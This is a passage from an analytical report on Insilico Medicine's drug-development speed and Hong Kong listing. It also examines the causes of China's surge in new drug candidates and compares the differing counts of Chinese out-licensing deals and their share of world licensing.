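The draft's rentosertib timeline also looks wrong. In earlier announcements, Insilico said it took 18 months to get from target to candidate and just under 30 months to get from target to Phase 1. Reaching Phase 1 in that time is still fast, but it took a year longer than the draft suggested.

The starting point for these timelines also varies. The 14 months for Insilico's obesity drug run from the start of the project rather than from the discovery of a target. With Hisun, a Chinese drugmaker, Insilico chose a candidate eight months after the companies signed their agreement. Most of Insilico's candidates act on targets that other companies already knew about, so much of the slow work of finding a target and proving its importance was complete before Insilico began.

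An average for drug candidates also excludes projects that never produced one. If Insilico abandoned some searches after two years, those searches wouldn't raise the average. The fairest comparison would be to split a large group of projects with similar targets evenly between teams using Pharma.AI and good teams without it, then count the failures on both sides. Neither Insilico nor Frost & Sullivan has published such a comparison.

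Even a fair comparison of Insilico's speed with the industry average would mix the effect of AI with the effect of location. Insilico sends much of its chemistry to contract laboratories in China, which are often quicker than Western ones. A company that used the same laboratories without AI might also beat 4.5 years. Insilico made fewer than 80 molecules for rentosertib and fewer than 200 for the obesity drug, while searches in the industry often take thousands. These low counts are better evidence for the software than speed is, since a fast laboratory doesn't reduce the number of attempts a chemist needs.

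Insilico probably finds drug candidates faster than most companies, but it is unclear how much faster and how much AI contributes. The advantage also applies to only a small part of a drug's development. Rentosertib took about seven years to get from the start of the project to the start of Phase 3.

### The Hong Kong listing

Insilico applied to list its shares in Hong Kong in June 2023, March 2024 and May 2025, and all three applications lapsed, according to The Bamboo Works' *BRIEF*. An application in Hong Kong expires after six months unless the company completes the listing or renews it. Insilico applied again in November 2025, and China's securities regulator approved the listing plan in December.

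Insilico's shares began trading on December 30, 2025. The company sold 94,690,500 shares and raised HK$2.277 billion, or about $294 million. Cooley's *Insilico Medicine Announces HK$2.28 Billion IPO* (2025) called it Hong Kong's largest biotechnology listing of the year. Cooley, a law firm, advised the banks on the sale, but other accounts give the same ranking.

Members of the public in Hong Kong applied for more than 1,400 times the number of shares on offer to them, and the price rose 42% on the first day, according to Pandaily's *InSilico Medicine Debuts on HKEX With Market Cap Exceeding ~US$2.4B* (2025). Professional investors, who had a separate allocation, applied for about 26 times the number set aside for them. In January the banks used an option to sell another 14.2 million shares at the original price, bringing the total raised to about HK$2.62 billion, or HK$2.35 billion after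 costs.

Insilico listed in Hong Kong under Rule 8.05, the exchange's ordinary financial test. Many young drug companies there instead use Chapter 18A of the rules, which lets them list before they have any revenue. Under Rule 8.05, a company must meet one of three standards. Insilico had been losing money and spending more cash than it brought in, so it could only have met the third, which requires a market value of at least HK$4 billion and revenue of at least HK$500 million in the latest audited year.

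The timing of Insilico's listing may have mattered. The company listed one day before the end of 2025, when 2024 was still its latest audited year. Its revenue was about HK$670 million in 2024, well above the minimum, but fell to about HK$440 million in 2025. If it had waited for the 2025 accounts, it would apparently have missed the standard and needed another route to list. Insilico hasn't given this as a reason for the date.

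Before the sale opened, 15 cornerstone investors agreed to buy shares worth $115 million, according to Deloitte China. Lilly put in about $5 million of this. The total matches Lilly's upfront payment in the March 2026 contract, but the two sums are unrelated.

Most of Insilico's money goes to developing drugs, although it presents itself to investors as an AI business. It plans to spend 48% of the proceeds on trials of its more advanced drugs and 20% on earlier ones. Another 15% is for new AI models and the research needed to test them, 12% is for the automated laboratory, and the rest is for general costs. By June 30, 2026, it had spent HK$255 million, about a quarter of it on AI.

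### Is Insilico a Chinese company?

Whether Insilico is a Chinese company depends on the test. It is not Chinese by incorporation, since its parent has been a Cayman Islands company since 2018 and the group's original parent was American. But incorporation is weak evidence of where Insilico does business, because many companies with nearly all of their operations in China also have Cayman parents.

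Insilico's Hong Kong listing is some evidence that its business is mainly Chinese, but foreign companies can sell shares there too. The mainland securities regulator's approval is stronger evidence. China requires companies registered abroad to file their listing plans with that regulator if they do most of their business on the mainland. Insilico's filing suggests that the company, its advisers or the regulator thought the rule applied.

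Insilico's owners and managers have ties to several countries. Zhavoronkov, who studied in Canada, the United States and Russia, held 7.4% of the shares in June 2026 and controlled the votes on another 0.7%. Ren, who studied in China, Singapore and the United States, held 1.5%, including shares he had yet to receive. Neither holds enough to control the company. Investors before the listing included Warburg Pincus, an American firm, and Qiming Venture Partners, which invests mainly in China. Both firms' representatives left the board in July 2026.

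At the end of 2025, 64% of Insilico's staff were in China. The share would probably be higher if it included contractors, who do much of the company's chemistry and animal testing.

Place of invention is the hardest test to apply, because a drug like rentosertib has more than one. A developer in one country may write the software that proposes a molecule, a chemist in Shanghai may change the design, and a contractor elsewhere in China may make it and find that it works. Under patent law, the inventors are the people who conceived the invention, wherever they were, while counts of drugs by country often use the location of the company's headquarters. Insilico could therefore count as Chinese in one database and as something else in another.

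For studying drug licensing, it is probably most useful to classify a drug by where its laboratory work is done, because that determines which country's scientists and contractors the buyer relies on. By that measure, most of Insilico's drugs are largely Chinese, even if their software is not. The drugs Lilly licensed are probably among them, because Insilico signed the contract a month before it chose its first drug candidate from the Emirates.

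## Why China produces so many drug candidates

Chinese companies put 827 new drug candidates into human trials for the first time in 2025, or 47.4% of the world total. Xinhua's *China to the fore in global pharma's hunt for new drugs* (2026) reported these figures from PharmCube, a Chinese data company. Ten years earlier, China's share was about 17%. Over that decade, the government removed a regulatory bottleneck and expanded the domestic market for new drugs, and companies had access to cheap laboratories and crowded hospitals. Researchers disagree about how much each factor mattered.

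### What the counts include

Goldman Sachs' *China Is Increasing Its Share of Global Drug Development* (2025) put Chinese companies' share of new drug molecules entering human trials at 46% for the first half of 2025. PharmCube measured almost the same thing over a longer period. The difference between 46% and PharmCube's 47.4% is too small to show that the share rose later in the year.

*Beyond Efficiency*, a Boston Consulting Group report (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), gives a third count. Using a different database, it puts China's share at 44% of 1,868 new molecules for all of 2025. That is about 822 Chinese drugs, nearly the same as PharmCube's number. But PharmCube's percentage implies a world total of only about 1,745, so the two databases differ mainly in how many drugs the rest of the world started testing.

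PharmCube excludes generics, copies of biological drugs, traditional Chinese medicines and improved versions of existing drugs from its licensing data, according to Valencia in *China's Out-Licensing Deals Bear Fruit in 2025*. PharmCube probably excludes them here too.

China's share of all drugs in development is lower, because that total includes drugs that entered trials years ago. China's share rose from 8% in 2015 to 32.3% in 2024, according to a JAMA study described in Axios' *China's rise threatens the drug world's status quo* (2026). The American share fell from 48.2% to 37.4% over the same period.

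### Clearing the backlog

In 2014 China's drug regulator received 8,868 applications, finished 5,261 and had 18,597 waiting, according to *Improving Regulation for Innovation* (Jia, Ma and colleagues, 2023). It had around 70 reviewers. Most of the waiting applications were for generics, but new drugs were stuck in the same queue. Companies that applied to test an innovative drug between 2013 and 2015 faced an average delay of 14 months, according to RAPS's *China Works to Reduce Massive Backlog*.

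China's drug regulator began a major reform in 2015. It raised its fees and used the money to hire staff, and by 2018 it had about 800 reviewers. It let drugs with clear medical value skip the generics queue and raised the penalties for falsified data, which discouraged weak applications. By 2020, companies waited about three months for permission to start a trial, down from between one and two years, according to Regulatory Focus' *China's Evolving Regulatory Environment* (2020). Caixin's *Beijing Fast-Tracks Novel Drugs as Medical Approvals Surge* (2026) reported that the regulator completed 19,375 reviews of all kinds in 2025, more than three times as many as in 2014.

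Jia and colleagues tested whether shorter waits led to more drugs. They compared 109 drug categories, some of which had much bigger cuts in waiting time than others. An extra cut of 227 days was associated with a 68% increase in INDs in 2018–2021. The categories with the biggest cuts had not been growing faster before the reform, which makes it more likely that the shorter wait caused the increase. About half of the additional INDs came from companies new to the field.

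### A bigger market at home

*From Free Rider to Innovator* (Barwick, Xia and Xia, 2026) gives most of the credit to a different reform, the expansion of public health insurance to more new drugs. Until 2016, China's public insurance covered few expensive new drugs, so most patients paid for them in full. The government then began offering drugmakers coverage in return for price cuts, which averaged 50–60%. Sales volumes rose so much that revenue from a covered drug doubled on average, and revenue from cancer drugs rose by 500%. Companies could then expect to earn far more in China from developing a cancer drug.

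Barwick and colleagues compared 332 disease categories and found that trials increased most where insurance began to cover the most drugs, and did not increase where there was no new coverage. They estimate that the insurance reform explains 43% of the growth in cancer trials between 2016 and 2024, and that scientific knowledge and returning talent together explain 24%. They estimate that faster trial approval increased the number of trials by only about 8%.

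The 8% and the 68% are hard to compare because Jia and colleagues estimated how INDs responded to a large cut in waiting time, while Barwick and colleagues estimated the reform's effect on trials of all kinds. The two reforms also took hold within about two years of each other. Insurance officials may have covered more drugs for diseases where companies were already active, which would exaggerate the effect of insurance. Both reforms probably mattered, since a company needs permission to run a trial and a reason to pay for it.

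Evidence for other kinds of state support is weaker. Companies outside the pilot cities for "Made in China 2025", a national industrial plan, increased their trials as much as companies inside them, but this comparison would miss any support that reached the whole country. Wu and colleagues estimate that government money made up about 36% of the $39 billion spent on developing innovative drugs in China in 2025. The American government provided only about 20% of the total in the United States, but that was at least three times as much money as the Chinese government provided.

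### Getting permission for a first trial

A company in China may start a trial if the regulator raises no objection to its investigational new drug (IND) application within 60 working days. The average review now takes about 50, according to CCFDIE's *Policy Interpretation of the Announcement on Optimizing of the Review and Approval* (2025), an official explanation of the rules. In 2025 the regulator added a 30-day track for certain drugs, including treatments for children and rare diseases and drugs in international trials. Companies that use it must promise to enroll their first Chinese patient within 12 weeks.

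The United States is faster at this step. An American IND takes effect after 30 calendar days unless the regulator objects. After this step, Chinese companies needed an average of 6.8 months in 2025 to get a first patient's consent, about four months less than in 2024, according to Cisema's *CDE Releases 2025 Annual Report on the Progress of Clinical Trials* (2026). Wu and colleagues estimate that China takes a month or two longer than the United States to get from the IND to the first patient.

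American companies lose more time before they apply. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wants detailed evidence of how a company makes its drug, even for a small first trial. Duke Clinical Research Institute's *Phase 1 Trials* (2026) reports that experts at a January 2026 meeting judged that such demands, together with FDA requests that go beyond safety, can delay a first trial by years compared with other countries. The experts did not measure the delay. Trials can start sooner in Australia than in China or the United States, less than 70 days after the company settles the trial plan. That may be why Insilico tests several of its drugs in Australia first.

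### Trials run by hospital doctors

Chinese companies can also get early human data without an IND. In an investigator-initiated trial, a hospital doctor gives an experimental treatment to a small number of patients. An ethics committee reviews the plan and the hospital approves it, usually without involving the drug regulator, as Morrison Foerster's *Li Ka-shing's CK Life unit eyes China* (2026) explains. The company can pay for a full application if the treatment seems to work, and has lost relatively little if it fails.

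Developers use these trials mostly for cell and gene therapies, so they matter less for pills like Insilico's. The trials can save a lot of time. Carl June of the University of Pennsylvania had promising laboratory results in 2016 for a new CAR-T therapy, which uses engineered immune cells to attack cancer. According to Fierce Biotech's *China approved the world's first solid tumor CAR-T therapy*, June could not run a trial until 2025 and believes it would have taken about a year in China. That is one scientist's guess about one treatment, but American companies also seem to think these trials save time. Umoja Biopharma, a well-funded American company, is running its first clinical test this way, Endpoints News reported.

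Lighter oversight also has risks. *Three deaths in China shake trust in the country's speedy clinical trial* (Cross, 2026) reported that three people had died in such studies, including two trials of gene-editing treatments. Participants in the Duke meeting also worried that patients in some countries may not give fully voluntary consent.

New national rules took effect on May 1, 2026. *China's new IIT rules expected to wipe out gray market* (Sami, 2026) reports that they tighten oversight of investigator-initiated trials and open them to more kinds of treatment. With approval from the national health authorities, hospitals may also charge patients for a treatment that has come through such trials. *New rules add rigor while fueling China's gene and cell therapy engine* (BioCentury, 2026) calls this a powerful incentive to use new therapies, but it could also tempt hospitals to offer them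 too early.

### Contract laboratories, pay and patients

A small Chinese company can hire nearby firms for almost every step of early development. Goldman Sachs describes research parks that may each hold 700 contract research firms and biotechnology companies. Wu and colleagues estimate that leading Chinese contractors charge 30–50% of what American and European rivals charge and finish in 60–70% of the time.

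A change in the law helped small companies use these contractors. Previously, a research company that wanted to sell its drug had to invest heavily in its own factory, according to Garrigues' *Corporate China Commentary* (2018). The government then separated permission to sell a drug from permission to make it, so a company can now own a drug and pay someone else to produce it.

Lower pay is the most obvious reason for the lower prices. Drug discovery salaries in China are about half those elsewhere, and salaries at contract firms are about 62% lower, according to McKinsey's *Biopharma R&D*. But wages explain only part of the total cost difference. McKinsey modeled the development of an antibody against a target that other companies had already proved. Assuming the same success rates everywhere, it found that development would cost a multinational drugmaker 2.7 times as much as a Chinese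 company.

In McKinsey's model, if the Chinese company spends $100 million, the multinational spends $270 million. The multinational's slower progress accounts for about $68 million of the extra $170 million, partly because a late launch leaves fewer years of sales before patents expire. Its higher wages add about $43 million, lower productivity $26 million and more expensive trial locations $17 million. Longer working hours in China are one reason for the productivity gap. McKinsey based the Chinese company on the best performers in China, so an average Chinese company probably has a smaller advantage.

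Patients also join trials faster in China. Many people there have untreated or poorly treated disease, and many of them go to a few big hospitals, where doctors can find suitable patients quickly. McKinsey puts enrollment at two to five times the global speed and the cost per Phase 1 patient at about a third of the global level. Clinical Trials Arena's *China's clinical trial infrastructure delivers up to 60% cost savings* gives a smaller saving of 50–60% compared with the United States, using figures from its parent company, GlobalData. The speed may be hard to maintain in cancer, where more and more trials compete for the same patients and doctors.

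### Returning scientists and Hong Kong's stock exchange

Many of the people who built these companies had trained or worked abroad. Wu and colleagues looked at the founders and senior scientific and medical managers of about 90 leading companies. Returnees made up 68% of these people at companies founded between 2016 and 2021, but 49% at companies founded since. They brought experience of multinational drugmakers that few people in China had at the time. The time and money this saved are difficult to estimate, and a sample of leading companies leaves out returnees whose companies failed.

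Companies were also short of money. In 2018 Hong Kong introduced Chapter 18A, which lets companies without revenue list on its stock exchange. Early investors could then expect to sell their shares within a few years, which made them more willing to back new companies.

No one seems to have isolated the rule's effect, but Chinese companies now raise large sums. Between 2021 and 2025, stock market listings, including those outside Hong Kong, and upfront license payments brought Chinese biotechnology companies about $40 billion, compared with $54 billion for American ones, according to Wu and colleagues. Sales of whole companies, however, totaled $10 billion in China and $405 billion in the United States. A Chinese company that needs money is therefore much less likely to find a buyer for the whole business, which gives it a strong reason to license its drugs.

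### The same program in China and the United States

A bispecific antibody is a protein that binds to two targets at once. According to Wu and colleagues, a company in China developing one for cancer takes 3–6 months to screen for a starting molecule, 3–5 months to improve the first hits, 2–3 months to make the antibody resemble a human one, and 2–6 months to make final adjustments. It then takes 13–18 months to run preclinical tests and work out how to manufacture the drug.

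The table uses the middle of each range. The American times for the first two steps are based on Wu and colleagues' estimates that finding a candidate takes about 60% as long in China as in America, and preclinical work at most 70% as long. The American costs of preclinical work and Phase 1, and the length of Phase 1, are the averages from Sertkaya and colleagues. The Chinese Phase 1 time is based on the assumptions that recruitment takes half of the American trial and is twice as fast in China.

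| Step | Time in China | Time in the US | Cost in China | Cost in the US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a candidate | 15 months | 25 months | $7 million | $28 million |
| Preclinical work | 16 months | 22 months | $6 million | $12 million |
| IND review and trial start-up | 9 months | 7 months | small | small |
| Phase 1 | 21 months | 28 months | $3 million | $7 million |
| Total | 61 months | 82 months | $16 million | $47 million |

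The company in Shanghai finishes Phase 1 almost two years earlier and spends about a third as much. These figures are rough because they mix sources, and because Wu and colleagues relied on a survey and interviews rather than matched projects. McKinsey's model gives a similar gap, with 36 months from the start of discovery to the IND in China and 54 elsewhere.

An investor can fund about three Chinese programs for the price of one American program. That matters most early in development, when a company benefits from trying several candidates. The advantage shrinks later, because a company that wants to sell a drug worldwide has to run much of its Phase 2 and Phase 3 testing outside China.

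### How original are the drugs?

Critics of Chinese drug development say most candidates are slightly better versions of known drugs, in fields where dozens of companies are doing the same thing. There is good evidence for this. China had 2,492 cancer drug projects in 2024, up from 1,349 in 2021. *Technological and industrial trends in China's pharmaceutical sector* warns that concentrating on established targets has produced many similar products.

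Official labels can make the drugs sound newer than they are. "Class 1" only requires an active substance that no country has approved before, so the twentieth drug against a familiar target can qualify if its molecule is new. Yet *China's Clinical Trial Registrations Surpass 5,000 for First Time in 2025* (Wu, 2026), a Yicai news report, described the 2,171 trials of Class 1 drugs as trials of first-in-class drugs.

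Wu and colleagues at Boston Consulting Group used a stricter test, counting a drug as potentially first-in-class if it was the most advanced in the world for its target and drug type. China's share of these drugs rose from 16% in 2020 to 34% in 2025, close to the American share of 38%. The next table shows why the 149 Chinese drugs qualified in 2025.

| What was new | Drugs |
|---|---|
| A combination of several targets | 67 |
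| A new type of drug for a known target | 44 |
| A diagnostic product | 22 |
| A target that no one had tried in patients | 11 |
| A return to a target that had failed before | 5 |

Only 11 of the drugs, a little over 1% of all Chinese candidates that entered trials that year, had a completely new target. But new targets are rare everywhere, and Wu and colleagues give no American figure. They also found less crowding than critics suggest. They looked at the 200 most popular targets in each country and found that the top 80 accounted for 80% of the Chinese drugs. In the United States, the top 109 accounted for the same share.

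Two academic studies found that novelty is increasing in Chinese drug development. Barwick and colleagues estimate that China's highly novel trials grew by 49–123% relative to America's, depending on how they measured novelty. One of their measures sets a low bar, counting any trial that scores above the median. Jia and colleagues asked whether a drug's target was new to American developers. They found little change within categories of drug, but companies that entered after the 2015 reform were more likely to pursue new targets and accounted for most of the overall increase in novelty. This suggests that the share of original drugs could keep rising as newer companies replace older ones.

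Chinese companies developed all 11 of the drugs with new targets or mechanisms that China approved in the first half of 2026, Xinhua reported, compared with four of 11 in all of 2025. The numbers are small, and foreign companies may not yet have applied for approval of their newest drugs in China.

China's position is strongest in bispecific antibodies and antibody-drug conjugates. A conjugate is an antibody attached to a toxic drug, which it carries to cancer cells while sparing most healthy ones. According to Goldman Sachs, Chinese companies accounted for about 70% of the world's development of conjugates and about 60% of its development of bispecifics over two and a half years. Wu and colleagues give lower shares, 60% for conjugates and 41% for bispecifics, probably because they counted every drug in trials in January 2026, including older ones. Since 2021 China has registered nearly twice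 as many first human trials of such antibodies as the United States and Europe combined, according to PharmaSource's *China Biopharma Out-Licensing Surges to Record $137.7B in 2025* (2026).

These drugs suit China's laboratories. A conjugate joins an antibody to a toxic payload with a chemical linker, and developers have to test many combinations to find one that is stable in the blood but releases the payload inside a tumor. Josh Smiley, president of the drugmaker Zai Lab, told Pharmaceutical Technology (2025) that Chinese companies are good at this because they can make and test new versions quickly. Wu and colleagues note that Americans still invent more of the new payloads and antibody designs.

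A drug with familiar targets can still be an advance. Akeso, a Chinese company, tested many pairs of targets before choosing the two for ivonescimab, a cancer drug. Both were well known, but no one had combined them in a single antibody drug. Goldman Sachs also mentions a leukemia drug developed in China that specialists consider the best in its class.

The criticism is more serious for diseases that scientists understand poorly, because making many versions of a molecule quickly is less useful when no one knows which target it should act on. China has 44% of the world's cancer and blood-disease drugs in trials but only 22% of those for the brain and nervous system, compared with 40% for the United States.

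### What AI adds

AI probably explains very little of the supply so far. Chinese trials began to pull away from American ones in 2016 and 2017, years before companies could use today's AI models to design drugs. According to Wu and colleagues, AI is most mature in the design of small molecules, the kind of drug usually made into pills. China's lead is largest in antibodies and cell therapies, where fewer companies use AI.

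Patent counts can give a different impression, because a company can patent software, or a family of computer-designed molecules that its chemists mostly never make, without putting a drug into a patient. The number of AI-designed drugs in trials would be a much better measure, but PharmCube and Goldman Sachs do not report that number in their totals. For a rough sense of scale, Insilico, one of the best-known companies in the field, has received 13 clearances to start trials in its entire history, equal to less than 2% of the number of Chinese candidates that entered trials in 2025 alone.

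Larger companies are now adopting the technology. *Can AI collaborations power China's next wave of blockbuster drug deals?* (Zhang, 2026) reports that AstraZeneca agreed in July 2026 to use an AI design platform owned by CSPC, a big Chinese drugmaker, to look for RNA-based drugs against two targets.

AI and cheap laboratories can partly substitute for each other. Good software reduces the number of molecules that chemists have to make, but this saves less money in China, where each molecule costs less to make. On the other hand, AI models need to learn from experimental results, which Chinese laboratories can produce in large quantities at low cost. Wu and colleagues think the United States still has more high-quality data.

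Choosing better targets would bring a larger gain, because it could get more drugs through Phase 2. In the IQVIA Institute's small sample, AI-enabled drugs did no better than others at that stage. Unless that changes, AI will mainly help China produce more early candidates, and it already has plenty of those.

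## How much is licensed from China, and how it is counted

When Lilly and Insilico announced their contract, Semafor's *Eli Lilly leans into AI drug discovery with new licensing deal* (2026) reported that a record number of non-Chinese companies had licensed Chinese treatments in 2025, but gave no figure. The data clearly support a record only for the number of deals. Mainland Chinese companies signed 157 out-licensing deals in 2025, up from 94 in 2024, according to PharmCube figures in Caixin's *Chinese Drugmakers Strike Record $136 Billion in Cross-Border Licensing Deals* (2026).

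There were fewer buyers than deals because some companies bought several times. *2025年药品BD出海总结* (杜 and 伍, 2026), a review by the brokerage Southwest Securities that draws on PharmCube's data, lists four deals by AstraZeneca in 2025. PharmCube's annual summary doesn't count buyers, but their number probably reached a record too. Without more buyers, each would have had to sign, on average, two-thirds more deals than the year before.

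The number of drugs differs from the number of deals because one contract can cover several drugs. 杜 and 伍 counted 159 molecules and 25 technologies or research platforms in the 2025 deals, but give no comparable figures for earlier years.

The record also covers only licensing. Evaluate, another data company, counted 142 deals of all types, including acquisitions and financings, with Chinese biotechnology firms by early December 2025. That was fewer than the 167 it counted in 2022, according to Fierce Biotech's *Despite geopolitical pressures, China biotech deals remain at pace* (2025).

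### Several totals for the same year

PharmCube puts mainland China's 2025 total at $135.7 billion in headline value. Reuters' *China biotech licensing boom to hit record in 2026 as pipeline swells* (2026) gives a PharmCube total of $137.7 billion in 186 deals for Greater China, which also includes Hong Kong, Macau and Taiwan.

If geography is the only difference between the totals, the wider area added 29 deals but $2 billion, or about $69 million per deal, compared with a mainland average of $864 million. Many of the extra deals may have had undisclosed terms. PharmCube adds up only the sums that companies disclose, so a deal with no public price adds to the count but not the value. The two totals may also cover different products. The mainland total excludes preventive vaccines, for example, and Reuters doesn't specify whether the wider one does.

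杜 and 伍 count a third total, $136.7 billion in 165 deals. At least one of those deals was not a license. BeiGene, a cancer drug company, sold the investment firm Royalty Pharma part of its right to royalties on a drug already on the market, for $885 million upfront and up to $950 million in all. Without that sale, their total would be $135.7 billion, the same as PharmCube's. But their upfront total matches PharmCube's only if the sale is included, so it is unclear whether PharmCube counted it.

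*After 230% deal size explosion, China is no longer the 'bargain basement'* (Fierce Biotech, 2026) gives Evaluate's narrower count of licenses between Chinese and Western companies.

| Count for 2025 | Deals | Headline value | Upfront payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| PharmCube, mainland China | 157 | $135.7 billion | $7.0 billion |
| PharmCube, Greater China | 186 | $137.7 billion | about $7.2 billion (calculated from the average) |
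| 杜 and 伍 | 165 | $136.7 billion | $7.0 billion |
| Evaluate, licenses to Western companies | 93 | not given | $5.6 billion |

The rise since 2021 is far larger than any of these differences. PharmCube's total for Greater China that year was $13.9 billion, according to PharmaSource, so the trade grew almost tenfold in four years. Reuters' figures imply that the average deal grew from a little over $200 million in 2021 to $740 million in 2025. That would mean roughly 65 deals in 2021, so the number of deals and their average size each grew about threefold.

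Counts for 2024 vary more. PharmCube's mainland total was $51.9 billion, while the data company GlobalData put it at $41.5 billion, according to Pharmaceutical Technology. 杜 and 伍 give $46.8 billion in their annual series, but their quarterly figures for 2024 add up to $59.9 billion. Even compared with the highest of these figures, the headline value more than doubled in 2025.

### What buyers paid upfront

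Buyers agreed to pay $7.0 billion upfront in the 157 mainland deals PharmCube counted, an average of $45 million per deal. That total is about 5% of the deals' headline value.

Average upfront payments for 2025 range from $39 million to about $141 million, mainly because data companies divide by different numbers of deals. Reuters' figure of $38.8 million for Greater China seems to be an average over all 186 deals, including those with no public upfront payment. Evaluate's average for early 2026 was $172 million, 22% more than in 2025, which implies about $141 million for 2025. But $5.6 billion divided by 93 deals is $60 million, so Evaluate probably leaves out deals with undisclosed payments. If so, its average covers about 40 of the 93.

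These averages don't describe a typical deal very well because three transactions account for $3.3 billion, or 47%, of the upfront money: Pfizer's license from 3SBio, Takeda's from Innovent, and the BeiGene royalty sale. The other 162 deals in the count by 杜 and 伍 averaged about $23 million upfront, a fifth of Lilly's $115 million.

However, Lilly's upfront payment was unremarkable as a share of headline value. The next table uses totals from 杜 and 伍, who treat the world's 20 largest drugmakers as a separate group. The last column and the rows that leave out particular deals are calculated from their figures.

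| Deals | Upfront | Headline value | Upfront share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All deals, 2025 | $7.0 billion | $136.7 billion | 5.1% |
| 20 largest drugmakers | $4.7 billion | $67.4 billion | 7.0% |
| The same, without the Pfizer and Takeda deals | $2.3 billion | $49.8 billion | 4.5% |
| All other buyers, without the royalty sale | $1.4 billion | $68.4 billion | 2.1% |
| Lilly and Insilico, 2026 | $115 million | $2.75 billion | 4.2% |

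The large drugmakers promised about half of the headline value but two-thirds of the upfront money. Smaller buyers have less cash, so they offer more of the price in payments that may never fall due. Some of the gap could also come from disclosure, because a contract with a public headline value and an undisclosed upfront payment lowers the upfront share calculated for its group.

Lilly's upfront share of 4.2% is close to what other large drugmakers paid, excluding the two biggest deals. It also fits the early stage of Insilico's drugs. In the preclinical deals with large drugmakers that 杜 and 伍 list for 2023–2025, the upfront share ranged from about 2% to 7%. Pfizer paid 20% upfront for a drug that had reached Phase 3.

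Upfront payments made up 7% of the more than $252 billion in licensing deals worldwide in 2025, according to J.P. Morgan. Subtracting PharmCube's Chinese deals from that total leaves an upfront share of about 9% for the rest of the world. This estimate is approximate because it combines two databases. Chinese licensors received a smaller share of the price upfront than licensors elsewhere, and a gap of that size would be hard to explain by counting methods alone.

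Headline values can also leave out shares that the licensor receives. Valencia reports that nine of the 2025 deals were with NewCos. In one of them, the Chinese licensor received $10 million and 24.9% of the new company's shares, and could receive up to $545 million in milestone payments. 杜 and 伍 record that deal at $555 million, which leaves out the shares. Headline values can also overstate what a licensor gains when it takes on costs. Innovent will pay 40% of the cost of developing one of the drugs in its Takeda deal, but the deal's $11.4 billion headline value doesn't subtract that expense.

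### A few companies dominate the total

Ten of the 54 licensors accounted for 60% of the headline value in 2025, according to an AI-generated summary that Caixin publishes with its article. That would be about $81 billion for the top ten, an average of $8 billion each, and $54 billion for the other 44, an average of $1.2 billion each. The 60% is plausible because, by the summary's figures, the three largest licensors, Hengrui, GeneQuantum and Innovent, signed deals worth about $40 billion in total.

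A single contract can therefore noticeably change the national total. Most of GeneQuantum's total came from one agreement worth more than $13 billion on paper, nearly a tenth of the year's headline value. Sources also disagree about which deal was the largest. Valencia, who works for PharmCube, names the $11.4 billion Takeda deal, while 杜 and 伍 list a $12.5 billion deal with GSK.

This concentration makes the total a poor guide to how an ordinary Chinese biotechnology company is doing. The number of deals is a better guide, since a small license counts as much as a huge one.

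### How a definition can leave out a deal

BioPharma Dive, a trade publication, keeps a public database of licenses from China. It includes deals from 2025 onward in which a drugmaker based in China licenses new human medicines to a company in the United States or Europe. It excludes generics, copies of biological drugs, and alliances that don't mention a specific drug candidate.

The last rule excludes many research collaborations, since they often start without a molecule. PharmCube counts deals for technology platforms, so a large collaboration could add billions of dollars to its total without adding anything to BioPharma Dive's. The rule about buyers excludes Takeda's deal with Innovent, about 8% of PharmCube's total for 2025, from BioPharma Dive's database because Takeda is Japanese.

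Lilly's contract with Insilico is hard to classify under several of these rules. BioPharma Dive might leave it out because the licensed drugs are unnamed. IQVIA (2026) excludes "AI-focused partnerships" from its count of Chinese licenses and could reasonably put this contract in that category. PharmCube's mainland total excludes Hong Kong, and its published notes don't explain how it would classify Insilico.

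Each of these counting rules makes sense for some purpose. A drugmaker looking for molecules to buy would want a list of named candidates, while an economist measuring what Chinese laboratories earn abroad would want research contracts included. Combining a number from one count with a percentage from another is a mistake because the two cover different sets of deals.

### China's share of world licensing

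Most estimates of China's share of world licensing fall between a quarter and a half, but some are well outside that range. The table includes figures from the investment banks Goldman Sachs, Jefferies and J.P. Morgan (2026); from IQVIA, Evaluate and McKinsey; and from the law firm Gibson Dunn's *2026 Life Sciences Industry Outlook*. The McKinsey figure comes from a Yicai news report, *创新药对外授权热潮下* (林, 2026).

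| What the estimate measures | Period | China's share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of licensing deals | 2025, to late in the year | about 50% | Goldman Sachs |
| Number of licensing deals | 2025, to late in the year | 26% | Goldman Sachs |
| Licensing spending | 2025 | about 33% | Jefferies, in BioPharma Dive |
| Value of licenses and acquisitions | 2025, to end of November | 21% | Evaluate, in Fierce Biotech |
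| Number of major deals | January–September 2025 | 38% | Gibson Dunn |
| Upfront payments | January–September 2025 | about 30% | Gibson Dunn |
| Drugs licensed by large drugmakers | 2025 | 40% | IQVIA |
| Licensing deals of the ten largest multinationals | January–June 2026 | about 50% | McKinsey, in 林 |
| Large drugmakers' deals with at least $50 million upfront | January–June 2026 | 42% | J.P. Morgan |
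| Upfront money in those deals | January–June 2026 | 68% | J.P. Morgan |

Much of the spread comes from whether deals are measured by number or by value. If China had 26% of the deals and half of the value, the average Chinese deal had nearly three times the headline value of the average deal elsewhere. But more of the Chinese deals' value was in milestone payments, so China's share of upfront money was lower. Gibson Dunn's 30% is a better guide than Goldman Sachs' 50% to how much money Chinese companies are sure to receive.

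China's share also depends heavily on whether acquisitions are counted, because buyers rarely acquire whole Chinese companies. J.P. Morgan counted $138 billion of biopharmaceutical acquisitions in 2025. PharmCube's $135.7 billion equals 54% of J.P. Morgan's licensing total, but only 35% of licensing and acquisitions together. Evaluate's lower figure of 21% also reflects its smaller total for Chinese deals, $92.2 billion by the end of November.

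The share is lower still if pharmaceutical deals of every kind count equally. By that measure, Chinese companies were 14.3% of sellers in 2025, up from 6.9% in 2018, according to 丁香园's *2020-2026Q1 医药交易报告* (2026). They accounted for more than 30% of the largest deals.

The period a figure covers matters because China's share has risen so fast. McKinsey's figure for the ten largest multinationals was 15% in 2023, less than a third of its level in early 2026. Press reports sometimes give different periods for the same estimate. Fierce Biotech attributes Jefferies' estimate of 32% to the first three months of 2025, while *China-made products account for 30% of global deals in 2025* (Sami, 2025) attributes it to the first six. Both give 21% for 2024, and Sami also gives 5% for 2020.

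Reports can also disagree about what a percentage measures. One Pharmaceutical Technology article describes GlobalData's figure for 2024, 28%, as China's share of all drugs licensed worldwide, but elsewhere the publication calls it China's share of large drugmakers' deals for innovative drugs. China's share is unlikely to be exactly the same in both groups.

Some of the disagreement remains unexplained. Jefferies and Goldman Sachs both seem to measure deal value in 2025, yet one finds a third and the other a half. They may have used different lists of deals, or Jefferies may have given more weight to money actually paid.

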